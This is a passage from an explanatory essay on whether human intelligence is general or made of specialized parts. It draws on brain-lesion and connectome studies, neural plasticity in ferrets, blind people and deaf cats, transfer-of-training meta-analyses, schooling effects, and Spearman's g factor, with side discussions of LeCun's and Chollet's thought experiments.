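Carruthers suggested that people combine the outputs of their modules by putting them into sentences. If he were right, damage to the language network should make it harder to solve new problems, but in these patients it didn't. The study left out people with obvious aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, so it can't show what happens when language is severely impaired. But Woolgar and colleagues cite other research in which people with severe aphasia could still do many kinds of complex thinking. Children may need language to develop some of these abilities, even if adults can manage without it.

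In a larger study, researchers reached a different conclusion about where reasoning takes place. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out which shape completes a pattern. Only patients with frontal damage did worse, especially if it was on the right side. The parietal lobe made a weak contribution, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Area Necessary for Fluid Intelligence Identified*.

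So it isn't clear how much the parietal part of the network matters. But both groups of researchers found that reasoning depends much more on some regions than on others, and the frontal regions they identified overlap with those that are active during many hard tasks. A module specialized for shape puzzles could explain the test results, but not why the same regions are also active when people do arithmetic or remember faces.

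### Intelligence and the whole brain

Some researchers think that general intelligence depends on how the whole brain works together. Ramsey Wilcox, Aron Barbey and two colleagues tested this theory in *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (2026), where "connectome" means the complete set of connections between brain regions. The researchers combined scans of brain wiring and activity from 831 young adults to predict each person's *g* score, which summarizes performance on many mental tests.

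Petrova (2026) reports in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence* that connections from across the brain predicted intelligence scores better than any single network did. Weak, long-distance connections were particularly useful for prediction. People with higher scores also tended to have "small-world" brains, in which nearby regions are closely connected and a signal can travel between any two regions in only a few steps. The researchers checked their results in another 145 people.

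Other studies cast doubt on some of this. Petrova (2026), in *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study*, describes research in which small-world structure and other whole-brain measures did not predict intelligence, although the connection patterns of individual regions did. According to the theory, certain regions also help the brain move into hard-to-reach states. Ng, Feusner and Hawco (2026), in *Structural and dynamic functional controllability*, found that different measures of this kind of control overlap so much that it is hard to link each one to a particular type of intelligence.

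A much larger study supports the more modest claim that the relevant connections are spread across the brain. In *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) analyzed scans of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84. They divided each brain into 85 regions and examined 818 connections between them. People with more wiring between regions scored higher on *g*, and this held for 72 of the 85 regions.

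The effects were small. On an IQ scale, someone whose wiring was one standard deviation above average would typically score a little under three points higher. Part of the effect comes from brain size, since larger brains have more wiring. When the researchers adjusted for the volume of each region, the average association across regions fell from 0.10 to 0.03.

Results like these don't show that people have a general faculty of reasoning, because a mind made entirely of special-purpose parts would also do better on every test if the whole brain were larger or healthier. The studies of brain damage are more useful here because they can connect the loss of an ability to a particular part of the brain.

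### How specialized regions can develop

A specialized region in an adult's brain may not have evolved for the job it does. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people could not read until the last two centuries, so humans can't have evolved a region for reading. Yet people who learn to read develop one, called the visual word form area. *The visual word form area (VWFA) is part of both language and attention circuitry* (Chen, Wassermann and colleagues, 2019) links this region to the older language and attention systems, which may help explain why it appears in a similar place in different people.

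Artificial networks can develop specialized parts without any evolved plan. In 2022, Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognize both faces and objects separated into one system for faces and another for objects, though the researchers had not programmed them to use different parts for the two tasks.

The way these networks learn helps explain this. After each mistake, training slightly changes the connections to make the same mistake less likely. Small differences in the distance between two eyes help tell people apart, but they don't help tell a car from a chair. If one part of the network has to serve both tasks, they will require conflicting changes to its connections, so training can reduce errors by giving each task its own part. The tasks can still share the parts that do something both need, such as finding edges.

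Language models also develop specialized parts as they learn from text. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) found that this specialization is similar in some ways to how the brain divides up the work of understanding language.

Experiments on machines show that a general learning method can produce a specialized region. Finding such regions in adults is therefore weak evidence that a mind began with special-purpose parts, or that it can't develop new ones. The experiments can't show how babies come to have a face area, and evolution may well have given babies a head start.

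### LeCun's scrambled optic nerve

On the AI Podcast, LeCun describes a thought experiment about a brain region that seems to have strong built-in assumptions. He imagines cutting a person's optic nerve and inserting a device that shuffles its million fibers. The shuffle is random but fixed, so the brain receives the same information as before in a different order.

LeCun said there was "no way in hell" that the person would learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. Cells in the visual cortex connect mainly with their neighbors. This normally works well because neighboring points in a picture tend to belong to the same object. After the shuffle, signals from neighboring points would reach distant parts of the cortex, so the cells that have to compare them would not be directly connected. LeCun concluded that the brain is specialized for a world in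 which nearby things are related.

He and John Denker had made a related argument in 1992. They suggested that a learner that started with no preference for any order of pixels might find it too difficult to work out the right order for a picture, whether in a lifetime or over the whole of evolution.

Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, tested this in 2007. They took small pictures of about 700 to 900 pixels, treated the order of the pixels as unknown, and tried to work out where each pixel belonged. Their method has four steps:

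1. Measure how closely each pair of pixels is related across many pictures. If two pixels usually become bright and dark together, their correlation is close to 1. If one is usually bright when the other is dark, it is close to −1.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance. The researchers ignored the minus signs, because two pixels on opposite sides of an edge are near each other even though one is bright and the other dark. With a correlation of *r*, the distance is √(−log |*r*|), which is 0.32 for a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 and 1.52 for a correlation of 0.1.
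3. Link each pixel to the four that are closest to it by this measure. The distance between two pixels that are far apart is then the length of the shortest path through the links, like a journey along a road network.
4. Arrange all the pixels on a flat surface so that the distances between them fit as well as possible.

The result may be a rotated or mirrored version of the original picture, which makes no difference to a learner. After correcting for this, the researchers measured how far the pixels typically were from their true positions.

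| Number of pictures | Typical error, in pixel widths |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.25 |
| 50 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 |

With a thousand pictures, the method could place almost every pixel close to where it belonged. It also worked on recordings of blues music, where each "pixel" was the loudness of one pitch at one moment.

Le Roux and colleagues explain that there are far fewer ways to order pixels than functions of those pixels. No brain could store most of the functions in LeCun's counting argument, but a brain has ample room to record how a device had shuffled a million fibers, which would take only about 2.3 megabytes, about the size of a phone photo.

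The researchers helped the learner by telling it to arrange the pixels in two dimensions and by assuming that related pixels are close together. They suspected that it didn't need to be told the number of dimensions, and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, later showed that correlations can also reveal that number, at least in simple black-and-white pictures. The assumption about related pixels is much more general than a map of the eye, since the same method could organize sounds.

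Some learning programs don't need to unscramble the picture. In the simplest kind of neural network, every input connects to every cell in the next layer, so no two pixels count as neighbors, and shuffling them makes no difference to how well the network learns. These networks usually need more examples than ones designed for pictures, because they have no built-in assumptions about the layout.

LeCun's thought experiment therefore doesn't reveal a limit on learners in general, though it may still be correct about the visual cortex. Le Roux and colleagues compared every pixel with every other one, which for a million fibers would mean about 500 billion comparisons. If cells in the cortex connect only with their neighbors, they have no obvious way to make most of these comparisons. Nobody has performed the operation on a person, so we can only guess how much sight would develop. But a person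 with a scrambled nerve could use a computer to unscramble the signals with Le Roux and colleagues' method, even if their visual cortex could never learn to do it.

### Ferrets with rewired brains

Mriganka Sur and colleagues carried out a less drastic version of the experiment on newborn ferrets, operating on them so that nerve fibers from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. When the ferrets were adults, parts of their auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does, and the connections between cells there resembled those in the visual cortex.

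In a later experiment, ferrets with this rewiring on one side of the brain learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. They could still detect lights after the researchers destroyed the normal visual pathway on that side. They lost most of this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex instead.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, dispute many scientists' view that this proves one part of the brain can take over the work of another. They argue that a region has changed its function only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a new kind of computation on it, and thereby contributes to behavior. The ferrets' auditory cortex did receive a new input, but only because surgeons had provided it. It also helped the ferrets notice lights, but they could do that without detecting angles, so the experiment didn't show that they could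 use the new responses to see shapes.

Makin and Krakauer think auditory cortex could detect lights because detecting a signal takes much the same processing whether the signal comes from an ear or an eye. Sur's team had similarly concluded that these sensory areas perform "similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

This explanation weakens the ferrets as evidence that the brain can turn any region into any other. Nobody knows, for example, what would happen if the fibers from the eye went to a part of the frontal lobe, which has a different structure. But if auditory and visual cortex work in similar ways, some of the difference between hearing and seeing comes from the input rather than from separate mechanisms that evolved for each sense, and in that respect the brain looks less specialized.

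### People born blind and cats born deaf

In people blind from birth, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to complex sounds, and some studies have also found activity during language and number tasks. Disrupting the visual cortex with magnetic pulses doubled the number of mistakes blind people made when reading Braille. Some researchers have concluded that, at birth, areas of the human cortex can take on a broad range of unrelated functions.

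Makin and Krakauer give several reasons for doubt. Pulses aimed at the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses aimed at the area that processes touch from the reading hand, which is unexpected because people read Braille by touch. The effects of a pulse also spread to other regions. Most of the unusual activity is in higher visual areas, which process information after the primary visual cortex does, and many of these areas also respond to touch and sound in sighted people.

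The areas often keep their old specialty as well. A region that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people also responds when blind people recognize a hand by touch. In blind people, the sounds of different kinds of objects produce patterns of activity similar to those that pictures of the objects produce in sighted people. When sighted people learned Braille, they used their visual word form area to read it with their fingers.

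The strongest evidence against touch and hearing taking over the visual cortex comes from children who were born with dense cataracts and got their sight back through surgery, some as late as the age of 12. They could see certain things immediately and even experienced an optical illusion that depends on perspective. A takeover should have made this impossible. Some light may have reached their eyes before the operation, but Makin and Krakauer note that visual circuits in fish can develop without any normal activity.

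Deaf cats show a similar pattern. Some cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating things at the edge of their vision. When researchers cooled a region that normally locates sounds, temporarily switching it off, the cats lost this advantage but could still see as well as hearing cats. Switching off the primary auditory cortex had no effect on their sight. The region that normally locates sounds was still locating things, but by sight instead of sound.

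These cases suggest that a brain region seems to do a fairly fixed kind of work, such as locating things or recognizing body parts, but can often do it with information from a different sense. This places regions somewhere between a blank slate and a module that accepts only one kind of input. Makin and Krakauer go further and write that true reorganization "does not exist". Their definition is so strict that any new ability can count as an old one that had lacked the right input, so it is hard to see what could prove them wrong.

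Their conclusion also matters less for general intelligence than it might seem, because a person can learn chess or chemistry without their auditory cortex taking on a new function. Blind people can read several Braille characters a second, a skill none of our ancestors needed, whether they do it by changing a brain region's function or by making better use of an existing one.

### The human brain in an octopus's body

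Chollet's idea of putting a newborn human brain in an octopus's body goes further than LeCun's thought experiment, because it changes the whole body as well as the eyes. Learning to control the eight limbs is a better test than survival, since a human baby left on its own would not live long in a human body either.

Brain research partly supports Chollet. Makin and Krakauer write that the cortex's map of the body is largely complete by birth, even though a baby has little chance to move in the womb. A brain with a map of two arms and two legs would start at a disadvantage in a body with eight arms and no bones. About two thirds of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, and it isn't clear whether a transplanted human brain would have to do their work too or only send them commands.

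The octopus's eyes might be easier because they form an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells, as human eyes do, so neighboring cells would still receive light from neighboring points. That would be less of a challenge than LeCun's shuffled nerve. But in his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky does not expect even this to go smoothly. He says that if the visual cortex were a simple blank slate, it should easily take control of octopus eyes, but he thinks it probably contains a lot of inherited structure that makes it better at vision than other parts of the cortex.

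Yudkowsky and Chollet therefore agree that the brain has strong expectations about the body, but they disagree about what follows. Yudkowsky argues that when something never changes in a species' environment, the species tends to evolve to rely on it, because being ready for anything else has no advantage. Human brains have always been in human bodies. If people had sometimes been born into random bodies, he would expect them to have evolved a motor cortex that could adapt to an octopus's body. The actual human motor cortex shows what evolution needed to provide, which may be much less than a brain with a different design could learn.

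He also suggests that people could use Chollet's own machine learning library, Keras, to train a program that controls the arms. Chollet could answer that this proves his point, since people would be relying on their culture's tools and knowledge and not on their brains alone. But they would still have to understand a body that no human has ever had, and no octopus could understand a human body in that way.

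## Training experiments on whether learning one skill improves others

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether learning one skill, such as reading Braille or steering an unfamiliar machine, improves others. They call it transfer when practising one task improves performance on another. Transfer is near when the tasks are similar and far when they differ greatly. Learning analytic geometry should help with calculus, for example, but it's hard to see why learning Latin grammar would.

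If the mind is a set of separate skills, practising one should leave the others unchanged, whereas practice that strengthens a general ability should improve every task that uses it. If gains from practice don't spread, there may be no general ability, or there may be one that practice doesn't change. Height, for example, helps adults play basketball and change light bulbs, but playing basketball doesn't make them taller.

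### Guessing areas and marking words

In 1901, the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth described early tests of transfer in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*. In one test, six people guessed the areas of paper shapes. They then practised on rectangles, checking the true area after every guess, until their average error was four square centimeters or less. Then they took the first test again without feedback.

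The table shows each person's error after practice as a percentage of the error before. A figure above 100% means the person got worse.

| Person | Rectangles of the practised shape | Other shapes |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 67% | 70% |
| Be. | 29% | 19% |
| Br. | 61% | 83% |
| J. W. | 111% | 175% |
| W. | 26% | 118% |
| E. B. | 42% | 75% |

Averaged over the six people, the error fell by 44% for the rectangles but by only 10% for the other shapes. Only one person, Be., improved more on the other shapes than on the rectangles. Be. had discovered a constant error in one direction during practice, and correcting for it helped with every shape.

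Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task probably improves another only where the two share "identical elements", such as a habit or an idea useful in both. Be.'s correction was one such element.

Thorndike and Woodworth found a similar pattern when people practised marking certain words on printed pages. W. spent about 250 minutes marking verbs. The time for a set amount of work fell from 617 seconds to 431, and errors fell from 22 to 11. On other parts of speech, W. was only 4% faster after the practice and made 50 errors instead of 15. T., however, made fewer errors on other parts of speech after practising verbs, and Thorndike and Woodworth warned against taking any one person's results too seriously. They also gave three of the tests twice to eight people who had no training in between. These people took 5% to 14% less time on the second attempt, so some apparent transfer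 may come from having seen a test before.

From these results, Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations". Tests of a handful of people guessing areas and marking words can't establish such a broad claim. Thorndike and Woodworth also acknowledged that they had measured how well people did on a second task, but not how quickly they could learn it.

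### What chess masters remember

Researchers can use chess to study people who have practised one skill for years. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a chessboard to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the position from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

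The researchers then put the pieces on random squares. All three players now did worse than the beginner had done with real positions, and the master did no better than the other two.

Chase and Simon explained this with "chunks", groups of pieces that a player recognizes as a unit. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but each item can be a chunk of four or five pieces. Similarly, anyone who reads English can remember the 17 letters of "the cat sat on the mat" after a glance, but few people could remember the same letters in a random order. Chess masters have learned to recognize groups of pieces as readers recognize words, but their memory is otherwise ordinary.

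Chess experts keep some of their memory advantage on random positions, although many textbooks repeated that they lose all of it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had only three players.

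The advantage was small, however. On the Elo rating scale, a player who is 400 points ahead should score about 91% against the weaker opponent. That gap went with remembering about five more pieces from real positions but only about one more from random positions. Gobet and Simon suggest that familiar chunks sometimes appear on a random board by chance, and a master knows more of them. Their computer simulation also remembered more of the random positions as it learned more chunks from real games.

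Years of chess seem to do little for memory in general. In 1927, three researchers gave psychological tests to leading chess masters, who did better than other people only on tests that involved chess material. Experts in Go, bridge, electronics, computer programming and basketball also remember meaningful material from their own field better than novices do, but lose that advantage when the material is random. Many of these studies were small, so they could have missed a slight advantage with random material, like the one found in chess.

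### Working memory, music and chess lessons

Training experiments are a better test than studies comparing people who had already become experts, because researchers decide who practises. In many of these experiments, researchers have tried to improve working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, hoping that reasoning and schoolwork would improve too. In others, children have taken music or chess lessons.

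Early experiments had encouraging results but were small. A typical one had about 20 people in each group, while reliably detecting a realistic benefit would take about 175. Small experiments can produce large effects by chance, and journals are more likely to publish those than findings of no benefit. Many of the early experiments also compared the trained group with people who were given nothing to do, so the trained group may have done better because they expected to. An active control group, which does another demanding activity, avoids much of this problem.

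*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), combined earlier meta-analyses covering 332 samples and 21,968 people. The table shows how much more the trained groups improved than the control groups, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.10 would be 1.5 points on an IQ scale. "Distant tasks" include tests of reasoning, language and mental speed. The last column also corrects for the tendency to publish positive results.

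| Training | Tested on | Samples | All control groups | Active control groups only | Active only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Memory tasks | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory | Distant tasks | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music | Distant tasks | 36 | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Distant tasks | 9 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All kinds, including video games | Distant tasks | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

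Practice at memory tasks improved performance on other memory tasks, but the benefit for less similar tasks almost disappeared when the control groups were also given an activity. Sala and colleagues doubt that even the gains on memory tasks came from better memory. People may just have learned methods that suit this kind of test. If their working memory had improved, their reasoning should have improved too, since the two are closely related.

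The correction method somewhat favors the researchers' conclusion, because when they found no clear evidence of an effect, they generally chose the estimate closest to zero. This makes little difference, since the effects with active control groups were already tiny before correction. The chess result is much less certain than the others because only three samples had an active control group.

The result for music is disputed. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of a later study by Sala and Gobet, reports a significant benefit from music lessons. It argues that the original analysis made music look worse by excluding tests similar to what the music groups had practised while keeping tests similar to what the control groups had practised. The objection is reasonable, but a benefit that depends partly on where one draws the line between near and far transfer is weak evidence that music strengthens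 a general ability.

Other reviews largely agree about far transfer. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* reports small, lasting gains on memory tasks and a very small, only marginally significant effect on reasoning. In *Cognitive training* (2023), Gobet and Sala again put the overall effect of far transfer at zero, with little or no real difference between kinds of training.

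### The effect of schooling

School lasts far longer than any of these programs and covers many subjects. People with more schooling get higher scores on intelligence tests, but this could be because children with high scores stay in school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people from three kinds of study designed to separate that possibility from the effect of schooling itself.

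| Kind of study | Gain per extra year of school, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Compare people with different amounts of schooling, adjusting for an earlier test score | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a law made children stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Compare children born on either side of the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

Each method has weaknesses. Adjusting for an early test score can't fully account for differences between children, and raising the minimum years of schooling mainly affects students who would otherwise have left earlier. The cutoff studies tested only children, so nobody knows whether the large gains they found last. But all three methods found gains, and the studies that adjusted for early scores still found a benefit in people in their seventies and eighties.

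The gains also extended beyond what schools teach directly. In the cutoff studies, an extra year of school added 6.2 points on tests of school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, and 3.8 points on other tests. This looks like the transfer to untaught skills that training programs failed to produce.

But the gain from schooling may not be a gain in general ability. Schools might teach several separate skills that many tests require, such as concentrating or thinking about abstract categories. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle this, because most of the studies reported scores on separate tests rather than an overall *g* score.

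In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) gave ten tests to 1,091 people in Scotland who were about 70 years old. Most had also taken an intelligence test at age 11. If schooling had raised *g*, it should have raised all ten scores, and the scores that depend most on *g* should have risen most. The researchers compared three statistical models, in which schooling affected only *g*, both *g* and some individual tests, or only individual tests.

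The last model fit the data best. People with more schooling did better than their childhood scores predicted on seven of the ten tests. The link with schooling was strongest for a test of verbal memory, but it also appeared on puzzles made of shapes. The other three tests, which required people to remember and sometimes rearrange short sequences, showed no clear link.

This is evidence against an effect on *g*, but it isn't decisive. All three models fitted the data well. The researchers had only one test from childhood, so they couldn't measure how each person's *g* had changed. Nearly 60 years of work and aging also separated that test from the later ones. An effect on seven varied tests is fairly broad, even if it consists of separate improvements. The schooling results therefore show that practice can help with many kinds of problem, but not that it strengthens a single general ability.

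### Narrow skills and a broad capacity to learn

Sala and colleagues argue that differences in learning speed can explain why some people do well in several fields, even if skills hardly transfer. They cite research suggesting that people with high cognitive ability take in knowledge faster, which makes them more likely to excel at several things.

Their meta-analysis doesn't test this explanation. A direct test would be to give the same people several unfamiliar tasks and compare how fast they improved at each. But the explanation fits the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Thorndike and Woodworth, by contrast, relied on early studies that found little or no correlation between different abilities.

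A person's expertise can therefore be narrow even though their ability to acquire expertise is broad. Chollet relies on the same distinction when he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills.

Weak transfer between skills is even a reason to believe in a broad capacity to learn. Suppose a person learns chess, then the piano, then chemistry. If chess didn't help with the piano and neither helped with chemistry, the person must have been able to learn each one without relying on the others.

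The chess studies weaken, but don't rule out, the possible objection that a different evolved mechanism learned each subject. Experts at bridge and at reading circuit diagrams have the same kind of memory for their field as chess masters do, although our distant ancestors did not play bridge or read circuit diagrams. A single way of learning patterns would explain this more simply than a separate mechanism for each field.

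The training results support the claim that humans are not universal, at least in practice. Gobet and Simon repeat an estimate that it takes about 10,000 hours of practice and study to reach a high level of expertise. Someone who practised eight hours a day for 50 years would have time for about 15 fields, and without much transfer between them, the last would take nearly as long as the first. This limits how many things one person can master more than how many they can learn to do passably.

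The results give much less support to the claim that the mind evolved as a set of special-purpose parts. The phrase "a collection of specialized capabilities", from the 2026 paper LeCun co-wrote, fairly describes what an adult has learned. But a chess master's memory for familiar groups of pieces develops only with practice, as does the brain's region for reading.

People's acquired skills can't be ranked on one scale, since a chess master may be a bad cook. But one person might still learn almost anything faster than another, and an experiment that only compares test scores before and after training can't rule that out.

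## Test scores, the g factor and its rival explanations

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. It seems to be evidence against the claim that people have only separate abilities, and many psychologists regard *g*, the factor that summarizes it, as a measure of general intelligence. However, at least three other theories predict the same correlations without a single general ability.

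### Spearman's schoolboys

The psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. His best measurements came from a preparatory school for boys. He ranked the boys in four subjects by their examination results, after adjusting for age, and obtained a ranking of their musical ability. He also tested how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. The pitch and music results come from the 22 boys taking music lessons. "English" covers everything the school taught in English, including history and geography.

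| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek, for example, also tended to be good at telling two notes apart. The correlations follow an order, which Spearman called a hierarchy. Every other activity correlates most strongly with classics, and music and pitch have some of the lowest correlations.

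Spearman explained this by supposing that every activity draws on something common to all activities and something specific to itself. Activities that depend more on the common part correlate more strongly with everything else. He described the common part as a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and most later disputes about *g* have been about whether it is one thing or many.

He also argued that errors of measurement made the correlations look weaker than they were. If two rankings of the same ability agree only partly, neither can correlate perfectly with anything else. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of two other numbers, which measure how well repeated rankings of each ability agree. He checked it with a shooting target. A man and a woman fired at the same series of numbered bands, and their hits correlated at 0.52. The man's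 attempts correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected figure was

0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36) = 1.00

This was the right answer, since both had aimed at the same bands.

Spearman then applied the correction to 24 children at a village school. Their ability to distinguish sounds, lights and weights correlated on average 0.38 with other people's judgments of their intelligence. After correction, this became almost exactly 1, and he concluded that what the senses have in common is also what the different kinds of intelligence have in common. The correction is sound, but it also multiplies chance errors, and 24 children are far too few to support such an exact result. The positive correlations have held up much better than this conclusion.

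### How to extract a factor

A factor is a quantity that researchers calculate from the correlations between tests rather than measure directly. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is the only thing two tests have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose four tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. They must all have the same loading, and its square must be 0.5, so each loading is about 0.71. The square of a loading is the share of the variance, or spread, in a test's scores that the factor accounts for, so here one factor accounts for half the variance in the four tests. The other half comes from abilities specific to each test and from measurement error.

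The loadings usually differ. Suppose test A correlates with test B at 0.72 and with test C at 0.54, while B and C correlate at 0.48. The square of A's loading is then

(0.72 × 0.54) / 0.48 = 0.81

which makes the loading 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C.

The calculation almost always produces some answer with only three tests, so checking whether a single factor fits requires more. If one does, a test should have the same loading whichever two others it is calculated with. In Spearman's table, the loading for classics is 0.93 when calculated with mathematics and music, 0.96 with French and music, and 0.98 with English and pitch. These are close enough to suggest that one factor describes the table well. Modern programs find the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once.

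The share of variance also depends on the method. Some researchers use the first principal component, which is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. It includes some variance specific to each test, so it gives a higher figure. For the four tests that correlate at 0.5, it accounts for 62.5% of the variance, compared with 50% for the general factor. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that the general factor accounted for 40% of the variance in four real tests given to thousands of British adults, and the first principal component for 55%.

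### How much g accounts for

In his 1993 book *Human Cognitive Abilities*, the psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed hundreds of published sets of test scores. He arranged abilities in three layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as memory and speed in the middle, and *g* at the top. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* cites Carroll among others for the finding that one factor accounts for about half the variance in human test scores. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a typical range of 40% to 60%.

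About half the variance therefore has some other source. Researchers can find *g* in almost all sets of scores, but the correlations between individual tests vary a great deal, as *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* points out. Two verbal tests usually correlate more strongly than a verbal test and a spatial one. Spearman noticed something similar when he compared two Latin tests with two French ones. Most of what the two tests in one language had in common was also shared with the other language, but about a quarter was specific to that language.

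A factor could simply reflect the researchers' choice of tests. In 2004, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues examined this by giving the same people three different sets of tests, and found that the *g* factors from the three sets correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a second study, with 500 Dutch seamen and five sets of tests. Many of the tests measured perception and dexterity, and few relied on words. Nearly all the correlations between the *g* factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, as low as 0.77, all involved a set of only four very similar puzzles, so its factor probably included skill at that kind of puzzle.

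The *g* factor could also reflect Western schools and the habits they teach. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham looked for *g* in existing scores from 31 countries. They chose samples where they thought it was least likely to appear if it was a product of Western culture. According to Utah Valley University's *UVU psychology research determines universality of intelligence*, they found it in 94 of 97 data sets. *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* describes a smaller study in which 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests. All 55 correlations were positive, and tests of word knowledge, such as pronouncing words, had particularly high loadings.

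The positive manifold therefore seems to exist in most or all human populations, though its strength may change. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* compares Austrian samples from 2005 to 2018. Average scores rose over this period, while the correlations between six parts of an intelligence test weakened slightly. This decline was not statistically significant, but the paper also cites a comparison of samples from 2007 and 2024 in which the decline was significant. The researchers suggest that people's abilities may be becoming more specialized. If the trend is real, the strength of *g* depends partly on how people live and what they practise.

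### Predicting school results

Deary, Strand and colleagues (2007), in *Intelligence and educational achievement*, followed more than 70,000 children in England who took reasoning tests at age 11 and national examinations (GCSEs) at 16. The researchers calculated one general factor from the reasoning tests and another from the examination results. The two factors correlated at 0.81, so each accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the other.

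The *g* factor helped to predict examination results in all 25 subjects, accounting for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design. Among children with average *g*, 58% passed at least five examinations at grade C or better. The figure was 91% for children one standard deviation above average and 16% for those one standard deviation below.

Few psychological measurements predict anything this well five years ahead. The correlation doesn't show that *g* causes good results, because children who scored well at 11 may also have had better schools or more help at home. Something other than *g* also matters, since girls had no higher *g* than boys but did better in every subject except physics. Still, a single score from a few reasoning tests helped predict children's results in subjects as different as mathematics and art, which would be surprising if people's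 abilities were unrelated.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner proposed in his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* that people have several separate intelligences. His original list had seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (skill in moving the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). His theory is a version of the claim that the mind is made of special-purpose parts, although the parts he proposed are much broader than a module for detecting cheaters.

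Gardner relied less on test scores than on evidence that brain damage can destroy one ability and leave others intact, and that some people are exceptional at music or calculation but ordinary or impaired in most other ways. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* explains his view that people are ready to perform some intellectual operations and unable to perform others, so it is wrong to think of them as having flexible, all-purpose mechanisms. The paper agrees that *g* is not clearly unified and gives the example of vision, which takes very complex processing but has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles.

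If the intelligences were fully independent, a person's score in one would not help to predict their scores in the others. Gardner would count mathematics and languages as separate intelligences, yet in Spearman's table mathematics correlated at 0.70 with classics and 0.64 with English. Even music correlated with everything else. Deary and colleagues also found that *g* helped to predict success in every examination subject.

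Gardner could answer that all written examinations require language and logic, whatever the subject. This objection is fair for an examination in music history, but weaker for Spearman's test of pitch, where a boy only had to say which of two notes was higher. It is more convincing for understanding oneself and other people, which none of these tests measured.

Gardner's theory also has some support in the same data. Music had one of the lowest average correlations in Spearman's table, and *g* accounted for less than a fifth of the variance in art. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school was far from the top in other subjects. A weaker version, in which people have several broad, partly independent abilities, would be close to the middle layer of Carroll's model. But there is little evidence for the stronger version. According to *The shared variance amongst the measures of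 individual differences and trait EI*, scientists still dispute the theory for this reason, while few now dispute that *g* exists.

### A statistic or a cause

McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, the factor that researchers calculate, from theoretical *g*, an unidentified mechanism in the brain that may produce it. The evidence for psychometric *g* is overwhelming, but theoretical *g* is a hypothesis about why test scores correlate. Agreeing that *g* exists can therefore mean accepting only the calculated factor.

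*g* may summarize test performance without causing it. Similarly, a cost-of-living index summarizes the prices of bread, rent and fuel, which often rise together, but a higher index doesn't make bread more expensive.

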